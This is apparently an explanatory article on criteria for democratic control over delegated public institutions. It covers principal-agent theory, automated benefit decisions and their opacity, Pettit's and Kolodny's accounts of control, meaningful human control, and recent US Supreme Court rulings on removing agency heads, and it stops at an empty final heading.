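# Criteria for democratic control over delegated institutions

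## Delegated institutions and the problem of controlling them

A delegated institution is a body that exercises public power on behalf of people who do not take its decisions themselves. Ministries, regulators, central banks and publicly owned companies are the usual examples, and together they make most public decisions in a modern democracy. They set interest rates, license medicines, inspect restaurants, fine motorists and pay pensions. Political scientists use a narrower term, non-majoritarian institutions, for the bodies furthest from electoral control. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* describes these as bodies that exercise public authority although no elected politician heads them and no parliament or local council controls them directly. Ministries fall outside the narrower term but raise much the same problem of control, since a minister sees only a tiny share of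 what a department decides.

Democracies delegate for three main reasons. The first is time. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of Dutch public agencies, reports that officials make millions of decisions a year on individual benefits, permits, tax returns and fines, far more than a legislature of a few hundred members could make. The second is expertise. Legislators can decide that drinking water must be safe, but they need chemists to find out whether it is. The third is credible commitment, the ability to make a promise that others will believe. A government that promises low inflation has a motive to break its word shortly before an election, when cheap borrowing would please voters. Firms and workers know this, so they raise their prices and wage demands in advance. The promise becomes easier to believe if the government hands control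 of interest rates to a central bank that it cannot easily overrule.

Credible commitment is hard to reconcile with democratic control. A minister who delegates to save time or get expert advice can keep the power to overrule, but one who delegates to make a promise believable has to give up at least some of that power, or the promise will be no more believable than before. Politicians sometimes try to take that power back. HKU Law's *Alec Stone Sweet et al on Reversing Delegation* (2023) carries the abstract of a study of such attempts, termed "de-delegation", and of elected officials' challenges to the legitimacy of central banks, regulators and courts. These disputes raise the question of what has to be true for a democracy to control an institution it does not run. Control here means, roughly, influence that reliably pushes the institution towards a result the controller has reason to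 want.

### The chain of delegation

Power reaches a delegated institution through a series of handovers called the chain of delegation. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed parliamentary government as such a chain. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in a book of the same title, traced the chain in 17 West European countries. They divided it into four stages: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants.

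British welfare benefits are a convenient example of a chain of delegation because Parliament wrote the last link, delegation to computers, into law. Voters elect the House of Commons, which sustains a prime minister, who picks a Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. In law the Secretary of State decides benefit claims, but in practice officials do so in the minister's name. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* also permits decisions "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", and where a contractor may take a decision, the contractor's computer may take it too. Parliament has since extended the section to newer benefits, including universal credit and the current state pension.

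Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that the section assumes human responsibility for the computers and dates from long before large language models. The wording also leaves a gap, because an officer can be responsible for a computer's operation without having looked at a single claim it decides.

Everyone in the middle of the chain of delegation oversees those below them and answers to those above. The Secretary of State, for example, oversees the department and answers to Parliament for it. A break at any point therefore affects everyone above it. If a minister ignores Parliament, officials who carry out the minister's wishes exactly do not give voters control over the department.

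### Principals and agents

Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. Strøm used these terms and the theory behind them to explain where a chain of delegation is likely to fail. His explanation relies mainly on two problems.

Before delegating, a principal faces the problem of hidden information. It does not know how able or honest the candidates are, or what they privately want, so it may pick the wrong one. Economists call this adverse selection, and a principal can guard against it by screening candidates. After delegating, the principal faces the problem of hidden action. It cannot watch the agent at work, so the agent may slack or pursue other ends. This is called moral hazard, and guarding against it takes reports, inspections and some way to punish. Strøm judged parliamentary government to be rather good at preventing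 adverse selection but less certain to curb moral hazard, and added that its screening devices were decaying.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply principal-agent reasoning to automated decisions. They argue that public agencies are agents of the public, which sees their outputs but rarely the effort or compromises behind them. An agency can therefore underinvest in good decisions without anyone noticing, unless the results are abysmal. It can also put its effort into avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. For example, the public is much more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits another crime than about a detained defendant who would have done no harm.

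The vocabulary of agency theory can suggest that the principal gives orders and a good agent obeys, an idea that theorists of representation have disputed for more than two centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of their constituents, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, took the trustee side. A central bank that raises interest rates against the public mood is acting as a trustee, and whether it has escaped democratic control depends on what one thinks control requires. Agency theory explains why control is hard but does not settle what an agency under control would do.

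### Prepared and executed decisions

A prepared decision is one that a person signs after a system has selected, scored, summarised or drafted it. An executed decision takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Bovens and Zouridis studied Dutch student grants, where decisions went from ordinary human ones to prepared ones and then to executed ones in about twenty years.

In the early decades of the scheme, officials knew many of the applicants and had great freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university without help. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters, but to automate each step, the agency had to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept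 or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 statute then specified in detail how to assess applications. From that point clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and no official considered an application unless the student objected.

The years when officers approved proposals by pressing a button count, by definition, as a period of prepared decisions, but for a student they can hardly have differed from the years after 1986. Bovens and Zouridis class the human part in individual cases as full, partial or none, and "partial" covers both the officer who thinks each proposal through and the one who presses the button. A signature on its own is poor evidence of who decided. This still matters in practice. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, records the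 benefits department's position that it did not make automated decisions and had only automated some rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE nonetheless found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions, and that a lack of transparency made it hard to see why.

Automated decisions still involve discretion, because someone has to turn the statute into software, define its vague terms and choose which data to use. Bovens and Zouridis regard the designers who do this as the successors of the old case officers. In one of their examples, designers built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the student grant system, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Cofone and Strandburg also hold that automation moves discretion to the people who design or buy the system. They cite Amazon, which trained a recruitment model on its past hiring and so carried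 an old bias against women into the new process.

This adds a link, often a contractor, to the chain of delegation between the minister and the case. The problem of hidden action moves there as well, and each choice has higher stakes because a designer's mistake affects every claim the system handles, whereas a prejudiced case officer affected only the files on one desk. However, the mistake is now in one place, where an overseer (a legislator, judge, auditor or anyone else with the task of checking the institution) could in principle find it, provided they can see how the system works.

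### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to people who cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that earlier discussion had tended to treat as one. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, summarises them as intentional, where the owner keeps the workings secret; illiterate, where the observer lacks the technical skill to follow them; and intrinsic, where the system is too complex for anyone to follow. How much of this opacity could a publicly owned institution remove?

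A government could remove the secrecy around the systems its agencies use, and it has few good reasons to keep it. The usual defence is trade secrecy, which exists so that firms can earn back what they spend on inventions. When a government builds its own system, the public has already paid for it, and Cofone and Strandburg see no case for trade secrecy, though some agencies still invoke it. They think the case is also often weak when a government commissions a custom system, because the contract price covers the development. The seller has a serious claim only when the government buys a product more or less off the shelf.

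The other common defence of secrecy is that people would game a system they understood. New York City's school officials have used both arguments to avoid disclosing how their admissions lottery works. But applicants can game only what they can easily change, and only where the system relies on a loose proxy for what it is meant to measure. They can't change their age or the choice of training data, for example. Public ownership therefore removes most of the excuses for secrecy, though someone still has to order the disclosure. Disclosure is enough when secrecy is the only problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its statistics are simple enough for any trained reviewer to assess, and only the vendor's legal protection prevents such a review.

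Lack of skill is harder to fix. Public agencies, parliaments and audit offices can hire statisticians, which helps the overseers but does little for claimants and voters, most of whom will never be able to read a model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that even people who are competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) for a human to work through.

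At that point the obstacle is complexity, which ownership does not directly affect. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it produced a particular output, so an agency could publish everything it has without helping its critics understand the decision. The agency does, however, choose which model to use. *The Tyranny of Data* (2016) names simpler, interpretable models as the main remedy but warns that they may be less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg answer that the loss is often small, and that even for an opaque model an agency can usefully disclose the system's objective and the data behind it. A public agency could therefore probably avoid most of the complexity in a task like checking benefit claims, but there may be no simple model that can summarise a long case file or draft a reasoned letter.

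### Four criteria and an invented agency

There are four competing accounts of democratic control. Under electoral authorization, an institution is democratically controlled if elected officials granted and limited its power. Under answerability, it must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Under contestability, people affected by its decisions must be able to challenge them at any time and get them changed if the challenge is sound. Under continuing responsiveness, its policy must tend to follow changes in what the public wants.

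The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the pairing of authorization and answerability to Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which treated authorization and accountability as the two formal dimensions of representation. In the encyclopedia's summary, accountability covers both the power to punish representatives and their responsiveness to constituents' preferences. It is better to treat these separately, since an agency can give a full account of a policy that the public stopped wanting years ago.

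The following example, in which the agency and all figures are invented, tests the four criteria. Suppose a public benefits agency handles 1,000,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent. The other 980,000 are sound. To catch the wrong payments, the agency installs a model that scores every claim and flags those above a threshold. Claimants whose claims are flagged get no money until an official has reviewed them. The threshold determines how many sound claims are held up along with the faulty ones, a calculation that belongs with electoral authorization.

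The agency makes both kinds of decision. When the model flags a claim, payment stops before anyone has considered the case, which is an executed decision. The review that follows is a prepared decision, because the official knows that the model flagged the claim. The minister who approved the model may not have known how good it was, which is a problem of hidden information. There is also a problem of hidden action, because outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewing officials read the files or press the button without reading them.

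## What control is, as distinct from influence and direction

The four criteria disagree about what gives the public control, partly because the word has several meanings. A voter, a board of directors and a set of election rules are each said to control something, but in very different ways. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished three conceptions of control in *Three Conceptions of Democratic Control* (2008). The weakest is causal influence, where the people control a government if what they do affects what it does. The strongest is intentional direction, where the people decide what they want and the government carries it out. The third is institutional control, where the rules a government works under reliably push it towards results people have reason to want, even if nobody gives it orders.

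### Influence that is not control

A working thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. A faulty one that switches the heating on and off at random affects the temperature at least as much, but it does not control the temperature, because it does not tend to bring the room to any particular level.

Making the influence systematic is not enough either. Imagine a government that finds out what its citizens support, counts everyone equally, and then does the opposite. If most people want shorter hospital waits, the waits get longer. Every citizen has influence, and all have the same amount, yet the people are plainly not in charge. (Citizens who worked out the pattern could pretend to want longer waits. If the trick succeeded they would have gained some control, which suggests that what they lacked before was influence in the right direction.)

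An essay on Pettit published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the example of a man who stands in the road waving his arms. He will distract drivers and change how they drive, but he cannot direct the traffic unless they recognise his signals as having some meaning and authority, as they would a police officer's. Public consultations may also fall short of control. An agency may well rewrite a draft rule after ten thousand people complain about it, but if nobody could have predicted in which direction the rule would change, the complaints influenced the agency without controlling it.

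### Why the people cannot simply give orders

Direction is the more familiar picture of democracy, in which the people say what they want and officials do it. But a group of people who are each consistent can issue inconsistent orders. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, gives an example with three voters. Some invented policies for the benefits agency make it easier to follow. Let p be the proposal that the agency should pay every claim within a week, and q the proposal that an official should check every claim by hand. The voters also decide whether the agency should do both.

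| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accept | accept | accept |
| Ben | accept | reject | reject |
| Cal | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Each voter is consistent. Ben wants speed but not universal checks, so he rejects doing both. But an agency that followed the majority on each proposal would have to pay within a week, check everything by hand, and not do both. Christian List and Pettit showed in 2002 that no rule treating all voters alike and all proposals alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of collective ones.

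Three people in a room could notice that their proposals conflict, talk it over and drop one. An electorate of millions can do that only by setting up a smaller body, which then makes the decision. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, therefore calls the people a "plan-taking team", as opposed to a plan-making body such as a state. Such a team can carry out plans that a constitution supplies, such as holding an election, but it cannot make new plans and pursue them through whatever circumstances arise.

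Even a coherent majority would not solve the problem. Rousseau thought that, under the right conditions, citizens who lose a vote were mistaken about the general will, which they share with everyone else. Pettit sees no reason why the losers should accept this. If they don't, a state that obeys the majority still imposes on them a will that is not theirs.

Popular control is still possible without a single popular will, and Ingham's *Rule by multiple majorities* develops a theory of it. In the table, Ann and Ben form a majority for p, Ann and Cal a majority for q, and Ben and Cal a majority against doing both. Each pair might be able to get its way on its own question if it cared enough, though the three pairs cannot all do so at once.

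### The market and the condominium

In the market version of institutional control, one of two versions, parties compete for votes as bakeries compete for customers. No customer tells a bakery what to bake, but bakeries that ignore their customers' tastes lose them, so bakeries as a group produce roughly the bread people want. Elections might discipline governments in the same way, without anyone having to work out what the people collectively want.

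Pettit does not think competition is enough, and the later writings give good grounds for doubt. Unlike customers, who can shop elsewhere if they dislike the local bread, citizens who vote for the losing party get the winner's policies anyway, and a persistent minority may lose every time. Leaving the country is a poor substitute, since no other state has to let them in. Rich people can also buy more attention from politicians than ordinary voters get. And politicians who want to win have a motive to tamper with the competition itself, for instance by drawing electoral districts in their own favour or publishing flattering economic figures.

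The condominium version starts from a block of flats. The owners share a roof, a lift and a heating bill, and they leave the management to a committee. They do not vote on every repair, but neither do they rely solely on the threat of electing someone else. They surround the committee with rules that leave it few ways to go wrong. Pettit outlines in the 2019 chapter how one might bind a governing committee, and the suggestions come down to about five devices:

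- The members face regular, competitive elections, with safeguards against the influence of wealthy or otherwise privileged groups.
- They have to defend each decision with considerations that count for everyone, so "it would suit the top floor" is no argument.
- Separate committees take the decisions where the hope of re-election would tempt the members to cheat.
- Independent auditors and reviewers examine all these bodies.
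- Anyone can challenge what they do, whether in court, in the press or on the street.

A constitution that is hard to amend holds the devices in place.

Delegated institutions appear here as instruments of control. An electoral commission or a statistics office that politicians cannot command is one of the separate committees. Its independence may be part of how the public controls the government, so having an unelected head does not prove that it is outside public control. Somebody must still control the statistics office, however, so Pettit exposes the separate committees to audit and challenge as well. Several bodies then check each committee, and none has authority over all the others. This can work only if the auditors and challengers can tell a good decision from a bad one.

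### The passport and the well-meaning committee

Independent bodies will sometimes refuse people what they ask for, but Pettit uses an example to show that people can still control a body that refuses them. A traveller who spends too much on impulsive weekends abroad gives a friend their passport and tells the friend to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday the traveller asks for it back, and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered with the traveller but does not dominate them. Domination means being subject to a power of interference that one has no share in controlling, and here the traveller set the terms on which the friend uses that power.

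A legislature can let a central bank set interest rates from month to month but keep the power to change the bank's mandate by passing a law. The legislature gives up quick intervention but can still change course through a slower process. If the bank then refuses to cut rates before an election, that doesn't mean control has failed.

The state differs from the friend in several ways, and Pettit tries to address each. Citizens did not set up the state, but Pettit replies that its existence is a legacy of history and not anybody's act of interference, so the only question is how it uses its power. The state also has power over millions, while the friend holds one person's passport, so no citizen can expect terms that suit them alone. Pettit thinks equal terms are all anyone can fairly ask for, since special terms would mean power over other people.

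The most serious difference is that citizens, unlike the traveller, never unanimously agreed to the terms. As a substitute for agreement, Pettit proposes that the constraints on the state should come from a system of influence to which everyone has equal access, and that everyone, or at least everyone willing to live on equal terms with others, should be ready to accept them. This is much weaker than an arrangement between friends, and Pettit presents it as an ideal that existing democracies only partly achieve.

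If interference can be compatible with control, good decisions can also occur without it. Pettit imagines a state run by a committee whose members are as conscientious as anyone could wish. When they settle which options to consider, how to vote and what to choose, they rely only on considerations that everybody regards as relevant. Citizens could hardly complain about the content of the decisions. They could still complain about the committee's power, because nothing forces it to decide in this way. Even real virtue would not help, in Pettit's view, since virtuous people can become corrupt or have lapses. The committee comes under control only when others can make it hard for the members to decide in any other way, and when everyone has equal access to the means of doing so. (How much constraint is enough is the business of Pettit's "tough-luck test", which belongs with contestability.)

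The difference between a forced committee and an unforced one would matter to claimants if the committee turned careless or hostile, and citizens have reason to care about that before it happens. Someone who cares mainly about results may find the distinction fussy, since a claimant who is paid correctly gets the same money from either committee.

Removing the committee's will altogether would resemble a case Pettit rejects, a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is built to do whatever citizens might wish. He argues first that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's sense of their own interests changed. This claim about what machines can do looks much less safe now than it did in 2019. His second objection would apply even to a perfect robot. Somebody has to decide to install it, and unless later generations can reopen that decision, they live under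 the will of the people who made it.

### Getting what one wants and having a say

The philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes policy that matches people's wishes from policy they influence. Rulers who happen to share the public's preferences, or who follow predictions of public opinion, may give people what they want without giving them any say. Voters on the losing side of a fair election have had a say even though they do not get what they want.

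Kolodny's defence of democracy in *The Pecking Order* (2023) rests on equal influence. If I have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence a decision, I cannot claim that the decision makes me inferior to some other person. Kolodny thinks that control in Pettit's sense is unattainable, because it would require each citizen to turn the state's commands into commands they give themselves. This objection has some force, since one vote among millions almost never changes a result. An individual voter can therefore have an equal share of influence but can hardly have control.

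Pettit answers that no citizen has to constrain the state alone. Citizens do it together, and the arrangement succeeds if it protects each of them. Pettit also finds Kolodny's measure of equal influence very undemanding. It counts two voters as equal if each has the same chance of deciding the outcome, on the assumption that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. With three voters and majority rule, Cal decides the outcome whenever Ann and Ben disagree, which they do in two of the four possible patterns, so Cal's chance is one half. If Ann and Ben always vote the same way, Cal never decides the outcome, but the measure still puts Cal's chance at one half. Kolodny acknowledges that the assumption is artificial and that a persistent minority can count as equal on this measure while having little actual influence.

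The government that does the opposite of what people support could also pass this test. Kolodny can reply that equal influence is only one of several conditions, and that officials must also use their power for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens for it. Pettit responds that it matters whether a constitution forces officials to meet these conditions or they merely choose to, and Kolodny seems content with the second, which would leave citizens with the well-meaning committee. Bistagnino objects instead that Kolodny's model may miss how far representation is an interactive relationship between representatives and the people they represent.

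### Whether a people can control officials without dominating each other

Thomas Simpson argued in a 2017 article that if freedom requires popular control, nobody can be free. The people are not an organised agent, so they can have the power to control officials only because they might coordinate. But any crowd might coordinate. Strangers in a restaurant could, for all anyone knows, join up to keep a new customer out. If the possibility of coordinating counts as power, everyone is at the mercy of countless groups, and nobody is free of domination. If it does not, the people have no power over officials.

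Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, argue that a group has the ability to do something only if its members would actually act together when each cared enough about the result. In their model, two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both contribute. Suppose each loses 1 by contributing and gains 3 if they succeed. If both contribute, each ends up with 2. If only one does, the attempt fails and that person loses 1. If neither does, both get 0.

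Two outcomes are stable here. Either both people contribute or neither does, and in each case neither gains by changing course alone. When neither contributes, raising the value of success from 3 to 3,000 changes nothing, because each still expects the other not to contribute. Ingham and Lovett conclude that people in this situation lack the ability to intervene, however much they care. They call such a group a multitude, and reserve the word "team" for groups that have solved this coordination problem.

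Strangers in a restaurant are normally a multitude, but citizens can be a team if institutions such as elections give them a way to act and they trust enough others to join in. For example, an official might order someone's arrest for publishing an article against the government. Citizens control that official if enough of them would respond with votes and protests, and if this would deter all but the rare official who does not mind losing office or going to prison.

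Kolodny goes further and objects that if the people can check the state, they can also stop checking it and so let it act against anyone they dislike. Pettit replies by comparing the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. This does not enable them to attack cyclists together or abandon the rules all at once, because they have no plan that assigns each driver a part. The reply is convincing about spontaneous conspiracies, but less so about a majority that votes for a party with a programme against some minority, since the election gives voters a ready-made plan and the party supplies the target. Pettit needs the courts and the other condominium devices to guard against that danger.

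Ingham and Lovett add that popular control mostly shifts discretion rather than eliminating it. Someone has to decide whatever the law leaves open, and if popular majorities do not, officials will. Their examples include central banks that set interest rates.

### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments came to agree that weapons which select and attack targets by themselves must stay under "meaningful human control", so that humans control decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. The phrase spread before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant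 facts around it. Tracing requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Tracking is close to what the random thermostat lacked, and the account likewise treats influence alone as too weak for control. A person whose task is to push a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but has neither the information nor the options to affect what matters. The Dutch student grant officers with their button were in much the same position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people can contribute substantially to an outcome and still lack control if they do not understand what the system can really do.

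This kind of control has a different purpose from Pettit's. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) describes the aim as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened. One responsible person is enough to close such a gap. Suppose the benefits agency's model delays exactly the claims that the minister has good reason to delay, and a named engineer understands the model and takes responsibility for its mistakes. The system could then satisfy both conditions, even if the minister had seized power in a coup. The public could not force that minister to do anything, just as nobody can force the committee.

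Public control can also fail when the public controls the minister but the minister does not control the agency's decisions. Parliament may be able to question, overrule and dismiss the minister, while the model stops claims for reasons that nobody, including the minister, chose or understands. For the public to control an automated decision, some people have to control the system, and the public has to be able to constrain how those people use it.

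## Electoral authorization

Electoral authorization is probably the easiest of the four criteria to apply. For a benefits agency, one checks that elected legislators passed the law that set it up and that the agency keeps within that law. Some people think a founding law is enough. Others think an elected leader must continuously renew the agency's authority through the power to dismiss its heads at any time. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court made the second view a constitutional rule for agencies that execute federal law.

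### Author and actor

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of authorization in *Leviathan* (1651). He called a person who acts for someone else the actor, and the person who owns the action the author. When the actor has authority, the actor's actions bind the author. For example, a buyer who authorizes an agent to bid for a house must honor a winning bid even if the house turns out to be damp. Hobbes thought that a crowd becomes a state when each member authorizes the same sovereign, and that every subject is then the author of everything the sovereign does. In his view, subjects can't accuse the sovereign of wronging them, because they would be accusing themselves.

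Few people would now accept an unlimited grant of authority, but Hobbes also allowed for a limited one, in which people own only the acts they permitted their representative to do. The laws that set up modern agencies work this way. If Parliament authorizes an agency only to pay benefits and the agency fines motorists, it has no authority for the fines and a court can cancel them.

Hanna Pitkin objected that this account settles who may act but not how they should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that authorization lets us judge whether a representative holds the position legitimately, but not how well the representative behaves. Two benefits agencies working under identical laws would have the same authorization even if one paid within a week and the other lost half the forms and was rude to people who asked about them.

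Authorization still matters despite Pitkin's objection, because a body that nobody authorized has no right to stop anyone's benefits, however efficient it is. But anyone who argues that authorization amounts to control has to explain how elected officials influence what an agency does within its limits. One answer is that they can fire whoever runs it.

### The chain of dependence

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair competition and consumer deception in the United States. A 1914 law gave it five commissioners with long fixed terms, no more than three from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these, but told them their service was inconsistent with the administration's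 priorities.

Slaughter sued and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same law. The reasoning extends to other agencies, and the Associated Press's *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) lists the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission among them.

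Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who has to take care that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. Nobody can execute all the laws alone, so the president needs officers. When they execute the law, they use the president's power and not their own.
3. The president can be responsible for these officers only if he can remove them at will, meaning for any reason or none.
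4. The FTC executes the law. It makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues them for penalties that can run to billions of dollars.
5. The president must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will.

The third step rests largely on a 1789 debate in the First Congress about who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. James Madison argued that only a presidential power of removal would preserve "the chain of dependence", in which officers of every grade depend on the president, and the president depends on the community. This is the chain of delegation described from the bottom up. Roberts ended the opinion with the same idea, that removal keeps officers accountable to the president and so keeps the president accountable to the people.

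The democratic part of the argument could persuade someone who doesn't care what Congress thought in 1789. Voters can judge a government only if they know who did what. Alexander Hamilton warned that when several people lead the executive together, they can hide their faults by blaming each other. Roberts wrote that with one president in charge of everything, people know whom to thank, blame or fire.

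The majority also doubted that independent agencies are as independent as they look. An agency that does not have to listen to the president may listen more to Congress, which controls its budget and can change its powers. If so, the agency is still under political control, but voters find it harder to identify who exercises that control.

This is a substantive answer to Pitkin. The president can immediately remove a commissioner who stays within the law but does the job badly or pursues policies the president dislikes. However, the answer depends on the second step, that commissioners are using the president's power. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, objects that the majority assumed this, and notes that the dissenters saw the commissioners as carrying out Congress's authority.

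### Whose authorization counts

Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, argued that a president has plenty of influence over the FTC without the power to remove commissioners at will. The president chooses its chair, can use the budget process to influence its policies, and can still dismiss a commissioner who neglects the job. The commission's priorities changed noticeably from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden while the 1914 protection was in force.

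The dissenters also thought that letting the president remove members at will would undo other limits Congress had set. The president could get around the requirement that members come from both parties by firing everyone from the other party, and could cut short a long fixed term at any time. The 2025 firings left the commission with two members, both Republicans. Officials who must please the president to keep their jobs may also be tempted to favour the president's friends. Sotomayor accepted that responsiveness to the president is valuable, but wanted to weigh it against stability and the impartial application of the law.

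Elected people had also authorized the FTC's independence. Congress passed the 1914 law, President Wilson signed it, and over the following century more than a dozen presidents accepted agencies of the same kind. Sotomayor admitted that neither side could be certain whether the change would make government more accountable or more oppressive, and argued that this uncertainty was a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president. Both sides in the Supreme Court were therefore defending electoral authorization. They disagreed about whether the legislators who passed a law or the president now in office should prevail, and the principle that elected people must be in charge is consistent with either answer.

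Living voters elected both the current president and the current Congress, which could have repealed the protection but did not. This counts against a reply the majority could make, that living voters chose the president while everyone who voted for the Congress of 1914 is dead.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about a problem that the ruling creates. Over ninety years Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps partly because it believed that the president would not control them. The president now does, so in Gorsuch's example a business out of favour with the White House could survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability is a good thing but "cannot be the only thing".

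Legislators authorized one kind of institution to make rules, and after a court decision another kind has the same power without a new vote. Congress will find it hard to take such powers back. It can grant a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep the power can veto a bill that withdraws it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Someone who relies on authorization as a form of control should probably ask how easily the authorizer could withdraw it, as well as whether it was given.

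### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The justices decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". According to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), no president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the bank in 1913. Trump tried to remove Cook in August 2025, citing allegations of mortgage fraud. She denied them and called them a pretext for punishing disagreement over interest rates.

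The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the case continued. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the law entitled Cook to notice of the charges and some chance to answer them. If a president could dismiss a governor at any time, without notice or court review of the reasons, "for cause" protection would mean almost nothing. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

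Accounts of *Cook* differ on how much it decided. The Congressional Research Service reads it as holding that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional (*Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). Chemerinsky stresses the narrow procedural ground and notes that the administration had conceded that Congress could limit governors' removal. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that anyone who wants to end the protection should do so through legislation (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought the Constitution allowed the president to remove Cook at will.

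The majority treated the Fed differently for historical reasons. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy in the early republic, and no president fully controlled them. Sotomayor asked why agencies that oversee nuclear power or dangerous products should not also be protected from political interference. The Fed also does things that look much like executing the law, such as seeking penalties of up to $1 million a day.

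History may be a good enough reason for a judge to treat the FTC and the central bank differently, but it doesn't help much with the question of democratic control. If the people lose control of a trade commissioner when the president cannot fire him, the same should be true of a central banker, and interest rates affect more people than most FTC rules do. Anyone who supports both rulings as a matter of democratic principle needs another reason for the distinction.

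### What a presidential election authorizes

The top link in Madison's chain connects the president to the community. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought presidents greatly exaggerate its strength. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), he examined the claim, which goes back to Andrew Jackson, that the people, by electing a president, instruct him to carry out particular policies. An election result shows who won and by how much, but not why people voted as they did. Woodrow Wilson, who championed the idea that the president speaks for the whole nation, won in 1912 with about 42 per cent of the vote. Ronald Reagan's supporters claimed a mandate in 1980 after he won just under 51 per cent, although many of those voters mainly wanted Jimmy Carter out of office.

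A candidate may win by a large margin even if most voters oppose every promise the candidate made. Suppose a candidate makes three promises, on taxes, immigration and energy. One fifth of voters strongly support the tax promise and dislike the other two. Another fifth feel the same way about immigration, and another about energy. The remaining two fifths dislike all three promises and vote for the opponent. The candidate wins with 60 per cent of the vote, although 80 per cent of voters oppose each promise. Dahl used an example of this kind in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956).

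Under Dahl's argument, elected presidents still have whatever powers the constitution and the laws give them, but they have no special right to tell everyone else what the election meant. Members of Congress also won elections and may interpret the result differently. Trump's statement to Slaughter that her service did not fit the administration's priorities established what the president wanted, but not that voters wanted a different policy on competition.

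The majority in *Slaughter* could accept all this, because its argument relies more on blame than on mandates. Voters don't need to have endorsed a policy in advance if they can punish a president for it afterwards. (How well that threat works as an incentive is a question about answerability.) But a voter has one vote for president every four years, and it has to cover the economy, wars, abortion, the candidate's character and several hundred agencies. Very few people will change their vote over a rule on how websites obtain parental consent, and a second-term president cannot run again. Removal at will may therefore give the president firm control of an agency but leave the public with little influence over how the president uses it.

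### A clear purpose, then distance

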